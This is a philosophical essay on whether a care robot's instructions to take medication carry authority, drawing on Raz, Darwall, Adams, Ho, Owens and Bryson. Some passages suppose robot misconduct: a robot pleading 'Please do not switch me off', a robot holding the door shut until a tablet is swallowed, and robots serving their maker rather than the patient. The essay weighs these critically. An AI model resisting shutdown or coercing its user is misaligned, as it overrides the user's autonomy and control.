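Placani distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true. Placani borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. You may believe that a very tall ladder is stable and still refuse to act on that belief until you have checked, because so much depends on it. People can also act on an assumption that they don't believe. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis gives Ruth a reason to act *as if* the robot were a legitimate authority, and that this is not a reason to believe that it is one.

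I don't find this fully convincing, since Raz can say there is nothing further to believe. On his account, to have a duty is to have the right kind of reason to act, so if Ruth has that reason, her duty is real. Placani's point has more force for someone who already thinks legitimate authority involves more than this.

Her worry about what it means to act well on your reasons seems more serious. Raz often called this conforming to "right reason", and Placani complains that he never fully explained the phrase. People with different values and traditions may disagree about what it requires. The dose example hides this problem because it stipulates which decisions were errors. That is fair enough for a double dose. But suppose Ruth skips the two o'clock tablet because she would rather be alert with her friend and accept a slightly higher risk of a stroke. Whether that belongs among her 150 errors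 depends on how much she values the afternoon. If a robot counts every missed tablet as a mistake, its excellent record by that standard won't show that it is better than Ruth at deciding how she should live.

There is also a practical difficulty, because to check whether the robot helps her, Ruth seems to have to keep weighing the reasons that its directives tell her to set aside. She can avoid this by checking at a different time. A pharmacist could review a month of the robot's directives, and if the record is good, Ruth could follow the robot for the next month without questioning each tablet. This would meet the knowability condition fairly well for questions such as whether a dose is due. The check matters because Ruth's impression that the robot sounds competent is poor evidence. People sometimes follow faulty robots, as the experiments described later show.

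### Choices that Ruth should make herself

A different objection to premise 4 is that decisions about your own medical treatment may be like Alf's choice of friends, in that it is better to make them yourself even if someone else would make them more skilfully. The law may reflect this idea, since it gives competent adults the right to refuse treatment. If the objection is correct, premise 4 is false for medicine in general, however good the robot's record is.

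This goes too far as a claim about every medical choice. A patient who asks a pharmacist whether two drugs interact, and does as the pharmacist says, hasn't given up anything important, because she had no special interest in working out the chemistry herself. But if she has to choose between a treatment that might give her another year and one that would let her spend her remaining months at home, the choice depends on what she wants from her life, and it would be strange to say she ought to hand it over to whoever has the best record.

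Ruth's two o'clock tablet involves both kinds of question. The robot may well know whether she can safely wait until four, since that is a question about the drug. Whether an alert hour with her friend is worth some extra risk is much more like Alf's choice. If we leave the second question to Ruth, the robot's superiority covers only the first, and gives it only theoretical authority, which is authority about what to believe.

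Raz admitted that his theory may not settle cases in the middle. Placani quotes him as saying that when the value of acting well and the value of deciding for yourself can't be compared, "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". This is a problem for anyone trying to derive a duty from the theory, since Ruth could examine her situation carefully and still not find out whether she has a duty.

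The objection is much weaker when other people are at risk. If Ruth's tablets treated an infection she could pass on to her friend, the choice would no longer be mainly about her own life. But she would already have had a duty to protect her friend before the robot said anything.

### From being right to being owed obedience

Premise 6 says that if premises 1 to 5 are true, the robot's directives bind Ruth. Himma has an argument against this that doesn't depend on the adviser making mistakes. He imagines someone who is infallible about morality and always tells you to do what morality requires. You ought to do everything this person says, but you ought to do it because morality requires it, and you would have had the same duty if the person had said nothing. By the same reasoning, a robot that was never wrong about Ruth's tablets would always tell her what she had most reason to do, but its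 instructions would add only information.

Raz's best examples to the contrary involve coordination. Before there is a rule of the road, nobody has a reason to prefer the left or the right. Once an authority tells everyone to drive on the right, everyone has a reason to do so, and the directive seems to have created it. Himma disputes even this case. He thinks a driver on the wrong side does wrong because she endangers people, given that others will keep to the rule, and not because disobeying the authority is wrong in itself. We don't need to settle that here, because nobody else has to plan around Ruth's tablet. Coordination might matter if a robot were directing people to different staircases in a fire.

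The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall (2010) raises another objection to premise 6 in *Authority and reasons*. He uses the case of a financial adviser, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises. A client would do better with her money by following the adviser's instructions than by deciding for herself, so the normal justification thesis appears to give him authority over her. Yet if she foolishly ignores him and buys the wrong shares with her own money, he has no right to demand that she comply, and she doesn't have to answer to him. Ruth and her robot are in much the same position.

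Darwall also thinks the thesis offers a reason of the wrong kind. If believing that your novel is good would make you happier, that gives you a reason to try to believe it, but it isn't evidence that the novel is good. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority give you a reason to treat them as one, but Darwall denies that they make the person an authority. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) agrees with Raz that an authority's directives pre-empt other reasons. He says they do so because people are accountable for complying with them, an idea from his own theory of who may make demands.

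Raz replied to Darwall that the thesis is meant only to show when a person has a duty, and that a person can have a duty without anyone having a right to demand that she fulfil it. For Raz, a duty is a reason that applies to you whatever you want, and the duties that authorities impose also pre-empt other reasons. If the client has such a reason, she has a duty, whether or not she is accountable to the adviser for it.

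This deals with the complaint about accountability, but it leaves the odd result that the client has a duty to buy the shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests two ways for Raz to avoid it. He could say that the adviser only recommends the shares if she wants to be richer, and since she is free to care less about money, she is free to ignore the advice. Or he could say that how she organises her finances is one of those matters where deciding for herself is more important.

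Either reply defends Raz's theory against the adviser example, but both also apply to the robot. Its directive amounts to "if you want the lowest risk of a stroke, take the tablet now", and Ruth is free to accept a little more risk for an afternoon with her friend. So a follower of Raz who denies that clients must obey their financial advisers will probably have to say that Ruth needn't obey her robot.

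Looking only at results raises a further problem. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, adapting a case from Bernard Williams, imagines that the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would be worse at the job than anyone else they might appoint. His obedience slows down their weapons production, so he acts better on his own reasons by obeying. The normal justification thesis then implies that the Nazis have authority over George, which is hard to believe. As one repair, N. P. Adams proposed in 2018 that an authority must also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. A care robot's ability to recognise a responsibility is at least as doubtful as its ability to intend an order.

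The George case also reveals a gap in the argument. Good results from following someone's directives show that it is valuable for you to follow them, but not that it is valuable for that person to have the power to put you under a duty. Ruth ends up with the same 15 errors whether the robot has that power or just gives very good advice that she follows out of habit.

### When the gap in ability grows

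If machines come to outdo people in more fields, the argument may look stronger, and one of Himma's objections does become weaker. He thinks you can usually get the benefits of an authority by giving its directives great weight, but he says this depends on the gap in ability between you. If your doctor is competent and you can't assess her advice at all, second-guessing her might lead to disaster, and you may be justified in letting her judgement replace yours. In 2007 he thought such cases were the exception among reasonably competent people. They would become more common as machines improved.

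Suppose, for example, that a new model of Ruth's robot makes only 4 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and that 2 of them are obvious to her. She would make 4 errors by always following it and 2 by overriding only the obvious mistakes. But just 3 wrong overrides would now leave her worse off than always following it. If she went on rejecting 30 correct directives, as she did with the old model, she would make 32 errors. She should still refuse a double dose when she is sure it is a mistake, but she should be much slower to conclude that she is sure.

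Greater ability doesn't support premise 2, however. Himma's most extreme case is an authority that is infallible about your interests, but he adds that it must always sincerely direct you to do what it believes is best for you. An extremely able robot that served its manufacturer's interests would meet the first condition but not the second. Ruth would be worse off with the new model, because it would be better at getting her to do what suited the manufacturer.

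Checking also becomes harder as the gap widens. If Ruth and perhaps even her pharmacist can't follow the robot's reasoning, they have to judge it by its results. That works for double doses and blood pressure, where mistakes eventually show up and people agree on what counts as one, but it works badly for questions like which job to take or how to spend a retirement, where people disagree about what a good result is. So we should expect the argument from better judgement to grow stronger first in fields with clear measures of success, and much more slowly elsewhere.

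The independence condition becomes more important as well. It applies to one matter at a time, and each small matter may meet it. It hardly matters whether Ruth works out her own tablet times, plans her own meals or decides which bills to pay first. But if she follows a machine on all of these and many others, she may end up deciding very little about her own life. The political philosopher Anna Stilz makes a related point about states, arguing that people can find it hard to see themselves as directing their own lives when institutions don't reflect their judgements and priorities. So a person could have good reason to follow each directive and still have good reason to object to the whole arrangement.

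The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2025 revision, citing work by Andrei Marmor from the same year, describes a distinction between *justified* and *legitimate* authority. On this view, an authority can be justified, meaning that it has the power to impose duties, without being legitimate, because there may be compelling moral reasons against having an authority with that power. Someone could therefore accept every step of the argument about Ruth and still hold that people should not put machines in that position.

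The argument for a duty to obey fails even for Himma's infallible director, the most extreme case of a gap in ability. You ought to do what the director says because the director is always right about duties you already have. Improving the robot brings it closer to the director and makes its instructions better evidence of what Ruth should do, but it doesn't give her a duty to obey. The argument therefore supports something close to what Quigley recommends: if the robot's record is good and someone independent has checked it, Ruth should normally take the tablet when it tells her to, and she should need a good reason to refuse. If she skips the dose to be awake for her friend, she may be making a mistake about her health, but she hasn't failed in any duty to the robot.

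## The argument from standing: who may make demands

If Ruth skips her two o'clock tablet after promising her daughter that she would take it, her daughter can demand an explanation. A stranger at the bus stop can't, even if he is a retired cardiologist and is right that she should take it. He lacks standing, the position that entitles someone to make a demand of another person or to blame them. Several philosophical arguments suggest that Ruth's robot is in no better position to make demands of her than the stranger is, and perhaps in a worse one.

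### Darwall on demands and accountability

Stephen Darwall, who objected to Raz that a client doesn't answer to her financial adviser, set out his own theory in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). In one of his examples, a man is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that there is reason to reduce pain wherever it occurs, but so could any bystander. Or you could demand that he get off, because it is your foot. He then has a reason that depends on your right to make that demand, and he answers to you if he stays put. Darwall calls such reasons "second-personal".

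He thinks you are morally obliged to do something only if somebody may demand it of you and may blame you if you fail to do it without an excuse. When you are obliged to keep off someone's foot, for example, the person who may demand this is either the owner of the foot or a fellow member of the moral community. On this view, the fact that a tablet would be good for Ruth doesn't oblige her to take it unless somebody is also entitled to hold her to it.

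Anyone who makes a demand also assumes that the listener can recognise the speaker's right and hold himself to respecting it. You don't demand anything of a branch that has fallen on your foot, because a branch can do neither. Darwall argues that the speaker claims the same abilities for herself, so people who make demands of each other treat each other as equals who can both answer for what they do. For example, if you shout at the wrong man, he can demand an apology.

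Suppose Ruth does as the robot says and the tablet turns out to be a double dose. She can complain, the robot can produce an apology, and the manufacturer can correct the software. But people also correct thermostats without holding them to account. To be held to account, a being must be able to see that a complaint is justified and change its conduct for that reason. If the robot can't do this, then on Darwall's theory "Take your tablet now" is not a demand Ruth has to answer. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* similarly suggests that his approach may not suit relationships with present AI systems, because they can simulate recognizing rights and duties but don't actually recognize them.

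The theory has trouble with people who can't be held to account either. A woman with advanced dementia may no longer be answerable for what she does, but if she shouts "Stop, you're hurting me", the nurse must stop. Darwall can say that other people make the demand on her behalf, as parents do for infants. That seems a reasonable reply, though it means that a duty can protect someone who has no power to enforce it. The reply doesn't support the robot's standing to make demands, because the tablet affects Ruth's interests and she can speak for herself.

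Darwall's theory doesn't limit standing to human beings. A robot would qualify if it could really understand a complaint and hold itself to what it owed people. It would then have the same standing as any person, including the stranger at the bus stop, who can demand that Ruth keep off his foot but can't tell her when to take her medicine.

### Four conditions for a right to command

In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams tries to explain what commanding someone requires beyond ordinary standing. He describes strangers who walk up to smokers in the street and say, "Stop smoking!" A common reply is something like "Just who do you think you are?" The smokers take offence because the command implies that they are ignorant about cigarettes or aren't entitled to decide for themselves.

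Someone who gives a command also asks others to make themselves vulnerable. Adams borrows an example about the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours may have planned their days around his regular walk. They couldn't blame him for staying at home if he didn't know this, but they could reasonably feel betrayed if he had demanded that they rely on his walk. A robot that told Ruth to throw away her own dosage chart and rely on its reminders would be making the same kind of demand, and somebody would need to make sure that she could still rely on them after the next software update.

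Adams concludes that one person has authority over another if, and only if, the relationship meets four conditions:

- **Duty:** the person receiving the command already has a duty that is important enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- **Precedence:** she is more likely to fulfil that duty by following the commands than by following her own judgement.
- **Acceptance:** the person giving the commands understands and accepts that she has authority, and accepts the responsibility that comes with it.
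- **Trustworthiness:** the person giving the commands is trustworthy enough, given how vulnerable obeying her would make the other person.

The precedence condition is essentially Raz's normal justification thesis, restricted to cases where there is already a duty. Raz asked whether it was better for Ruth to decide for herself, while Adams asks whether she has a right to. An interior designer might greatly improve your living room, but he still needs your permission to come in. Ruth ordinarily has no duty to take the tablet, so the robot fails the first condition, as would a human nurse.

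Consent can create a duty to obey, as when an employee signs a contract. So can a duty to help others. Adams imagines that you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far out of phone range, when you find some badly injured and unconscious hikers. You have a duty to help them, and your friend knows much better than you how to do it. If she also accepts responsibility and is trustworthy, you must do as she says.

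The robot might come closer in a similar emergency. Suppose Ruth finds a neighbour on the landing who has stopped breathing, and while they wait for the ambulance the robot tells her to press harder on his chest. She has a duty to help, and she will probably do it better by following the robot. Trustworthiness is harder to judge, because Adams takes it to require both competence and a commitment to acting for the right reasons. In another version of his story, the doctor mainly wants to study hiking injuries, so you should check her instructions against your own judgement and use them only as information. The same would be true of a robot whose maker had designed it to prolong emergencies to get useful footage. But a robot built only to help the neighbour might have something close enough to the right commitment.

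That leaves acceptance of responsibility, which seems impossible for a robot that doesn't understand what it is asking of Ruth. Adams says that even someone otherwise well placed to command can lack authority because she refuses to take responsibility.

Ruth should still press harder. Adams makes a similar point about a government that ignores its responsibilities to its citizens. Such a government has no standing to demand obedience, but its citizens may still have to follow its rules on storing industrial chemicals, because the rules are a good guide to safe storage. If Ruth stops pressing because the robot annoys her, she wrongs the neighbour, not the robot.

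The acceptance condition may be too strict. Adams defends it by pointing out that parents who abuse a child lose their powers over the child. This shows that people can forfeit a power by failing badly in its duties, but not that they must understand a power before they can have it. A nineteen-year-old lieutenant may have little idea how serious it is to give orders, and his soldiers may still have to obey him.

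Adams can answer that the lieutenant's authority belongs to the army. He says an official's authority comes from the whole institution, so a particular clerk need not be trustworthy if the system that appoints and checks her is. This reply defends his theory against the lieutenant example, but it also weakens the case against obeying robots. If an institution can accept responsibility for a thoughtless clerk, it might be able to do so for a machine.

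### Ho on interference by robots

Besides speaking, the robot might hold the front door shut until Ruth has swallowed the tablet. Ho asks whether it makes a moral difference that a robot does this rather than a human.

Some writers on robot ethics count a robot as a moral agent if its behaviour has morally good or bad effects and conforms to moral rules, whatever goes on inside it. One proposal is a "Moral Turing Test", which a robot passes if observers can't tell its conduct from a morally good person's. Ho doesn't endorse this idea of moral agency, but he thinks it tempts people to accept what he calls the equivalence thesis, that the same moral reasons are available to humans and robots in the same circumstances.

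Reasons, in this sense, are facts that count for or against an action, whether or not anyone thinks about them. Some of these facts depend on who is acting. For example, Mary takes her obese seven-year-old son James to a doctor named David. Both adults have a reason to protect James's health and a reason to respect his wishes. Because James is her son, Mary also has a reason that David lacks, which might permit her to force James to lose weight when David may not.

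Ho argues that every human being has a weaker reason of the same general kind towards every other. He takes the idea from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who called feelings such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because people have them in response to the goodwill, ill will or indifference of others. Suppose Jane falls on the stairs, and Charlie, a stranger, sees that she is in pain and walks away. Ho thinks Charlie may have had no duty to help, since Jane could get up by herself, but he had a reason to show concern, and Jane has a reason to resent him. If he had come over and she had waved him away, it would still have been proper for him to ask again whether she needed help.

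Ho calls this a *human-relative reason*. Robots without feelings don't have it, because they have no goodwill to show and are not participants in human relationships by default.

Ho's main example is Tom, a man who is seriously ill, in great pain and determined to end his life. In one version a robot stops him, although he has thought his decision through. In the other, a passer-by named Rachel tries to talk him out of it, fails, and then stops him. Ho assumes that both interventions are justified, but he finds the robot's more awful. Unlike the robot, Rachel acts out of care for Tom. Tom can also resent Rachel for overriding him, which may relieve some of his anger, whereas resenting a machine with no will is pointless. A human rescuer could even apologize and be forgiven, as Ho points out in discussing a character in the film *I, Robot* who can't forgive robots for saving him from drowning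 rather than saving a young girl.

Ho concludes that, other things equal, a robot's interference with someone for their own good is harder to justify than the same interference by a human. If either could step in equally well, the human should do it.

### When a robot blames someone

Ho also uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame. According to Scanlon, to blame someone is to take their action as showing something about them that damages your relationship, and to see the relationship differently as a result. Ho imagines Will and Lizzy, a married couple, arguing in a shopping mall about whether to buy a luxury item. Kate, a passerby, tells Will he should listen to his wife. Will can reply that it is none of her business. Her blame is meddling because the argument hasn't damaged any relationship with her.

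If the couple argue so loudly that they disturb everyone nearby, Kate may properly blame them for the noise. In Ho's view, a robot shopping for its owner in the mall may not blame them, because the noise doesn't disrespect the robot. So there is always some reason against using robots to blame people, though other reasons may outweigh it. By this standard, Ruth's robot could report a missed dose but shouldn't scold her for it, though her daughter might be entitled to.

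People form bonds with robots, and an owner may feel closer to her robot than to most human strangers. Ho replies that this doesn't give robots in general a human-relative reason. He thinks the comparison to pets fails because a dog at least has feelings towards its owner. An owner can choose to treat a robot as a companion, much as someone can choose to adopt a child, but humans are in relationships with one another without having to choose it. If the owner agrees to let the robot interfere with her, the interference is no longer against her will, so it isn't paternalism.

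A different objection is that robots stand in for the people who deploy them. If Ruth's daughter installed the robot out of love, its interference might express that love. Ho agrees that gratitude and resentment should go to the people who design or deploy a robot, but he denies that acting through a robot is morally the same as acting in person. He describes a father who buys the best care robot available to bring up his daughter. The robot behaves just as a loving father would, but the daughter may still reasonably feel that her own father doesn't love her enough, because he doesn't spend his time with her.

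Ho admits two limits to his argument. It excludes robots that are persons, so it would not apply to a machine with real feelings towards Tom. The human-relative reason can also be outweighed, for instance if the task is dangerous or the robot is much better at it. This could happen if Ruth wakes confused at three in the morning and reaches for a second dose when only the robot is there.

The case of Tom has a further weakness. Being able to resent Rachel may make her intervention easier for him to live with afterwards, but it is hard to see how that gives her a reason to intervene. Nobody can usefully resent a safety barrier on a bridge, since it has no will, yet few people would think the barrier harder to justify than a stranger who grabs someone's arm. Rachel's care seems more relevant. But if actual care is what matters, a bored security guard who stops Tom because it is his job cares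 no more than the robot does. If being human is enough, Ho still has to explain why that should matter to Tom when the human is indifferent to him.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't directly settle whether Ruth has a duty to take the tablet, since a reason for the robot not to interfere isn't a reason for her to skip the tablet. The argument matters to her duty mainly through blame. Darwall and Owens both think that having a duty leaves a person open to blame. If they are right, and the robot is in no position to blame Ruth, then any duty she has to take the tablet must make her answerable to somebody else.

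### "Please do not switch me off"

Suppose Ruth gets tired of the reminders and reaches for the switch, and the robot says, "Please do not switch me off." This raises a different moral question from the one about the tablet, because the robot now appears to be asking for something on its own behalf. Researchers have staged scenes like this with real robots, and the results are discussed later.

Something has moral status if it matters morally in its own right, so that people can wrong it. A dog has moral status but no authority. If it scratches at the window of a hot car, you ought to let it out because it is suffering, and you would have the same duty if it were lying quietly on the back seat. The scratching is only evidence that something is wrong. Similarly, if the robot could suffer from being switched off, Ruth might have a duty to leave it on, and its plea would be evidence of that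 duty, not its source. But she would not have to wear a blue cardigan just because the robot asked her to.

If the robot were a person, its words might matter more, but still not as commands. Adams mentions that people have a right not to be struck, which boxers waive when they step into the ring. Someone who says "Don't hit me" is declining to waive a right they already have, not exercising authority over you. A robot with a right to continued existence could likewise decline to waive it, but that would give it no say over Ruth's tablets.

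The plea may also come from the robot's goal rather than from suffering. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* distinguishes interests based on welfare from those that depend on a goal. A system with no welfare may still need electricity to complete its task. Ruth's robot can't remind her about the six o'clock dose while it is off, so its goal of keeping her healthy alone could explain why it asks to stay on.

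The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people are far too ready to believe that they owe robots something. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that didn't function at all, and many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that robots should be "servants you own", and that an owner who is tired of a robot can turn it off. In her view, a robot can be a servant without being a person, and it would be wrong to let people think otherwise.

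The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that it is safer to be generous in recognising agents, because trivialising a being that can feel would do so much harm. Bryson replies that generosity does harm too. People have limited time for forming relationships, and they might have spent the time they give a robot with each other. Companies can also use machines to escape responsibility. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station at six on a Sunday morning, where a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or find you a taxi to the airport.

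In *Robot Rights* (2018), the philosopher of technology David Gunkel disagrees with her approach. People usually try to find out what a thing is before they decide how to treat it. Gunkel objects that properties such as consciousness are hard to define and can't be observed from outside. He draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to suggest that people have to respond to another being before they know what it is, and that moral status arises from such encounters. He doesn't conclude that every robot has rights, but on his approach Ruth can't dismiss the plea just because somebody manufactured the robot. He also worries about how owning slaves, even mechanical ones, affects the owners.

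His approach makes moral status too easy to manufacture. A company could give its robot large eyes and a trembling voice so that customers would feel unable to cancel their subscriptions. A system in a server rack that could suffer, but had no face or voice, might get no consideration at all. What a machine can feel must count for something, even if it is hard to find out what it feels.

Bryson's argument has a different gap, since it is strongest as advice about what to build. Bryson says in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". If somebody ignores this sensible advice, Ruth still has to decide whether she may press the switch. Not everyone accepts the advice, either. The philosopher Petersen thinks we could create artificial people with full ethical standing like our own, and he rejects the conclusion that giving them menial work would be a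 new form of slavery.

When a care robot's only sign of having feelings is a sentence that a programmer could have written, Bryson's answer is the better one, and Ruth may switch it off. If she is in doubt, she could check whether it will keep its memory and start again in the morning. If so, being switched off would be more like sleep than death.

### AI supervisors and teachers

People expect different things of friends, teachers and managers, and may carry these expectations over to machines. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* sorts the expectations by four functions of relationships: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. The model behind it predicts people's moral judgements fairly well. In a sample from the United States, the norms people attached to different relationships predicted their judgements of behaviour better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. However,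 the model describes what people expect and doesn't establish whether their expectations are correct.

Obedience is a matter of hierarchy. Ideally, both sides of a hierarchy have a stake in the result and suit their roles, the subordinate follows reasonable instructions, and the superior earns trust, partly by taking responsibility for difficult decisions. An AI supervisor could aim to keep workers productive and satisfied, but that goal reflects the employer's stake, and the supervisor has no welfare of its own that depends on the outcome. It may plan shifts very well and still be unable to take responsibility when one goes wrong.

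If authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, then an AI supervisor may be like a small child who orders her older siblings about. They may play along, but she hasn't obliged them to do anything. The paper leaves open whether authority requires this capacity. It also predicts that if an AI teacher explains things well and responds kindly to struggling pupils, its pupils could feel obliged to hand in their homework when it tells them to, and not only because the school stands behind it. If they really are obliged, the school's role in setting the homework is a much better explanation than the AI's instruction.

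A military commander can't tell an off-duty soldier how long to play video games, but machines could make such limits harder to see. The same assistant on a nurse's phone might set her shifts for the hospital and tell her at eleven at night to go to bed. The two instructions would sound alike, but her contract may oblige her to follow the first, while she can ignore the second.

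## Authority passed to a robot by patients, doctors and the law

Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, even though the light has no mind, no better judgement than theirs and no standing to blame them. The duty comes from a law made by a legislature, which also gave somebody, usually a local highway authority, the power to decide which junctions have lights. If a film crew left an identical light at the end of a private drive, nobody would have to stop for it, because nobody with authority over drivers would have put it there.

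A machine's directives carry delegated authority when a person or institution that has authority acts through the machine. A traffic light has this kind of authority, and the driver's duty is the same whether the light gives an order or only relays one. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, note that delegation and organisational rules can attach authority to a machine's outputs even if the machine doesn't understand its role. They are describing how people come to accept such outputs, but the outputs bind people only if the organisation also had authority to pass on.

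When Ruth's robot says, "Take your tablet now," we can ask who authorized the instruction and what that party has the right to require of her.

### If Ruth told the robot to insist

Ruth may have set this up herself. In January she told the robot, "I'll make excuses in the afternoons, so don't let me off." This is advance self-binding, which means arranging now to limit a choice you expect to make badly later. The standard example is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing. He told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released.

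In June, Ruth says, "Not today." Owens's argument implies that she has no duty to take the tablet merely because the order is really her own. Owens argues that nobody can command herself, because a command shifts responsibility to another person. Ruth can bind herself with a promise, but whoever receives the promise can release her from it. She would need her daughter to release her if she had promised her daughter, but she could release herself at two o'clock if she had promised only herself.

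Giving the robot a job didn't put it in charge of Ruth either. Someone who works on another person's behalf takes instructions from that person, and a later instruction can replace an earlier one. Owens gives the example of a chauffeur, whose employer can cancel an instruction mid-journey. So Ruth's "not today" replaces what she said in January.

In January, Ruth gave the robot permission to nag her. Five reminders in ten minutes would ordinarily be an intrusion, but her consent made them acceptable. Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, distinguishes such consent, which permits someone else to do something, from a promise, which puts the speaker under an obligation. Ruth did not oblige herself to swallow anything, and she can withdraw her permission.

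Self-binding can still be useful when people expect to lose the ability to decide. Odysseus's sailors were right to ignore his change of mind because the song had taken away that ability, as he had predicted. Similarly, some people with bipolar disorder sign a statement while they are well, asking doctors to treat them in a later manic episode even if they refuse at the time, and Dutch law lets a court order treatment based on that statement. Ruth, however, still understands at two o'clock what the tablet does, and she now knows that a friend is coming at three, which she didn't know in January.

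Suppose there is no friend, and Ruth can't be bothered, as she predicted. Her judgement in January was probably better, so it is good advice and she would be wise to follow it. The robot could play back the recording and ask her to wait ten minutes before she decides. If she says no again, it should stop.

### What a prescription can require

Ruth has no duty to obey the robot even if it is passing on her doctor's prescription. A competent adult may refuse medical treatment, even if she will die without it, and a doctor who injects a competent patient against her will generally commits a battery, an unlawful touching. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors to assume that an adult has capacity, the ability to make the decision for herself, until someone shows that she doesn't. She has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough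 to decide, weigh it and communicate her decision. The Act also forbids anyone to conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision is unwise. When Ruth says, "I know it raises my risk of a stroke, but I want to be awake at three," her refusal is fairly good evidence that she has capacity.

The requirement of consent in medical ethics leads to the same result. Treating a patient without her permission would wrong her, and the doctor's knowledge is no substitute for that permission. The doctor should explain what Ruth would be risking, and has theoretical authority about that, but has no right to command her. Owens allows one exception. If a doctor and her patient were both in the army, the doctor's rank, rather than her medical degree, could entitle her to back up her advice with an order.

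Even the instruction in a prescription is meant for the pharmacist rather than the patient. It authorises the pharmacist to supply the tablets. The traditional symbol ℞ stands for the Latin *recipe*, "take", originally an instruction to the apothecary about which ingredients to use.

Nobody can pass on a power they don't have, so the robot is still only giving advice, which may be out of date. If the doctor wrote the prescription in March and Ruth has since started another medicine, the doctor might no longer give the advice the robot is repeating.

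### When the law requires treatment

The right to refuse has exceptions. The most familiar is loss of capacity, though this changes what carers may do and doesn't really give the patient a duty. If an infection made Ruth delirious and she no longer understood what the tablet was, the people caring for her could decide for her, and English law would require them to act in her best interests. Nobody could fairly blame Ruth for ignoring words she can't understand, so the robot would do better to speak to her carer. The robot also shouldn't decide that she has lost capacity, because if it counted her refusals as evidence, refusing a tablet could lead to her losing the right to refuse.

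A court can put someone under a legal duty even if she understands everything. Kendra's Law, passed by New York State in 1999, allows a judge to order some people with serious mental illness to follow a treatment plan, which may include medication, while they live in the community. The order doesn't allow anyone to force them to take the medication, but if they stop, a doctor can have them brought to a hospital for up to 72 hours to find out whether they need to stay. If Ruth were under such an order, she would have a legal duty to take her two o'clock tablet, and the robot would be reminding her of that duty.

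The clearest cases involve infectious disease, because other people share the risk. Tuberculosis treatment takes months, and patients who stop early can infect others or develop a strain that the usual drugs don't kill. Health workers therefore often watch patients swallow each dose, and New York City's health commissioner can order someone with active tuberculosis to complete treatment under observation. In England, a magistrate can order an infectious person to isolate or stay in hospital, but not to accept treatment.

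If a robot gave the same instruction about the same drug to a patient in Brooklyn who was under such an order and a patient in Birmingham who was not, only the patient in Brooklyn would have a legal duty to swallow it. The patient in Birmingham may still have a moral duty not to infect her neighbours.

### Orders from an employer

Sam, a care worker, is in Ruth's flat when a robot tells Ruth to take her tablet and tells Sam to record the dose and then go to number 14. Ruth is free to refuse the tablet, but Sam probably has a duty to go, because the care agency he works for sends its instructions through the robot.

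Owens explains the difference by comparing employees with independent contractors. A plumber who has agreed to mend your boiler does not break his contract if he refuses your order to start on the gutters. An employee has agreed to something more open-ended. Owens takes the reason from the economist Ronald Coase. When machinery breaks down or colleagues call in sick, negotiating a new deal with every worker would cost too much, so firms have managers who can tell people to do something else.

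Not every agreement gives one person the power to oblige another just by giving orders. Someone who chooses to enter a clubhouse may have to put up with a porter who insists on a tie, if only to avoid a scene, but hasn't given the porter that power. On Owens's account, Sam has gone further by promising to act on the agency's behalf and follow its instructions, and the agency answers for what he does when he follows them.

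The authority covers only the job. A boss can't require an employee to drive the van at twice the speed limit, or give him orders about his marriage. Within the job, though, even a foolish order can be binding, because a firm couldn't function if its employees followed only the instructions they agreed with. So Sam has to go to number 14 next even if number 9 is nearer. On Raz's account, the robot's directives would bind Sam only if it were better than him at planning his round, but here they can bind him even if it is worse.

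Sam's contract presumably lets the agency send instructions by robot, just as it could by text message, but the agency is still responsible for them. Suppose Sam goes to number 14 as instructed, and a patient at number 9 misses her insulin. If the agency replies that "the system decided", it claims the authority but refuses the responsibility, and on Owens's view it can't have one without the other.

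The agreement must also be voluntary. Owens points out that most people have to work but can usually choose whom to work for. That choice would be worth less to Sam if every agency in town directed its staff with the same software.

### Where the chain breaks

A legislature or an employer may pass authority to a machine through a supplier and its engineers, and the transfer can fail at any step.

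A robot may give instructions that nobody authorised it to give. If it tells Sam to halve Ruth's dose, he has no duty to do it, because the agency can decide where he goes but not what Ruth's doctor prescribes. Like Owens's soldier, Sam has to check that an order is within the sender's authority. That seems fair when he can ask a manager, but it is harder on him if the robot uses the same voice for the agency's rota, the doctor's messages and the software's own suggestions. The robot should at least tell him where each instruction comes from.

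Something similar happens online on a much larger scale. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Lazar describes how governments protect digital platforms from liability for pirated material as long as they remove it promptly. The platforms have built algorithms to find this material, and because the platforms mainly want to avoid costs and lawsuits, they predictably remove too much. Lazar says they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

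The chain of authority can also break when the software makes an error that nobody would endorse, such as sending Sam to visit a man who died on Sunday. The agency never asked the software to arrange visits to people who have died. It did let the software choose the route, so an instruction to visit number 14 before number 9 still carries the agency's authority, even if the order is a bad one. The test is what the agency had set the software to decide beforehand, because an agency that could choose afterwards which errors to own would disown those that cost it money. The same reasoning applies to a traffic light that sticks on red. The legislature required drivers to wait their turn, but it didn't require them to wait indefinitely, and many American states let motorcyclists ride on if a light fails to detect them.

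Sometimes officials endorse an instruction they had no power to give. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to Australians who, according to its calculations, had received too much in benefits. It averaged people's income over time, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. The government had no legal power to raise debts on that basis alone, so official approval did not make the debts valid.

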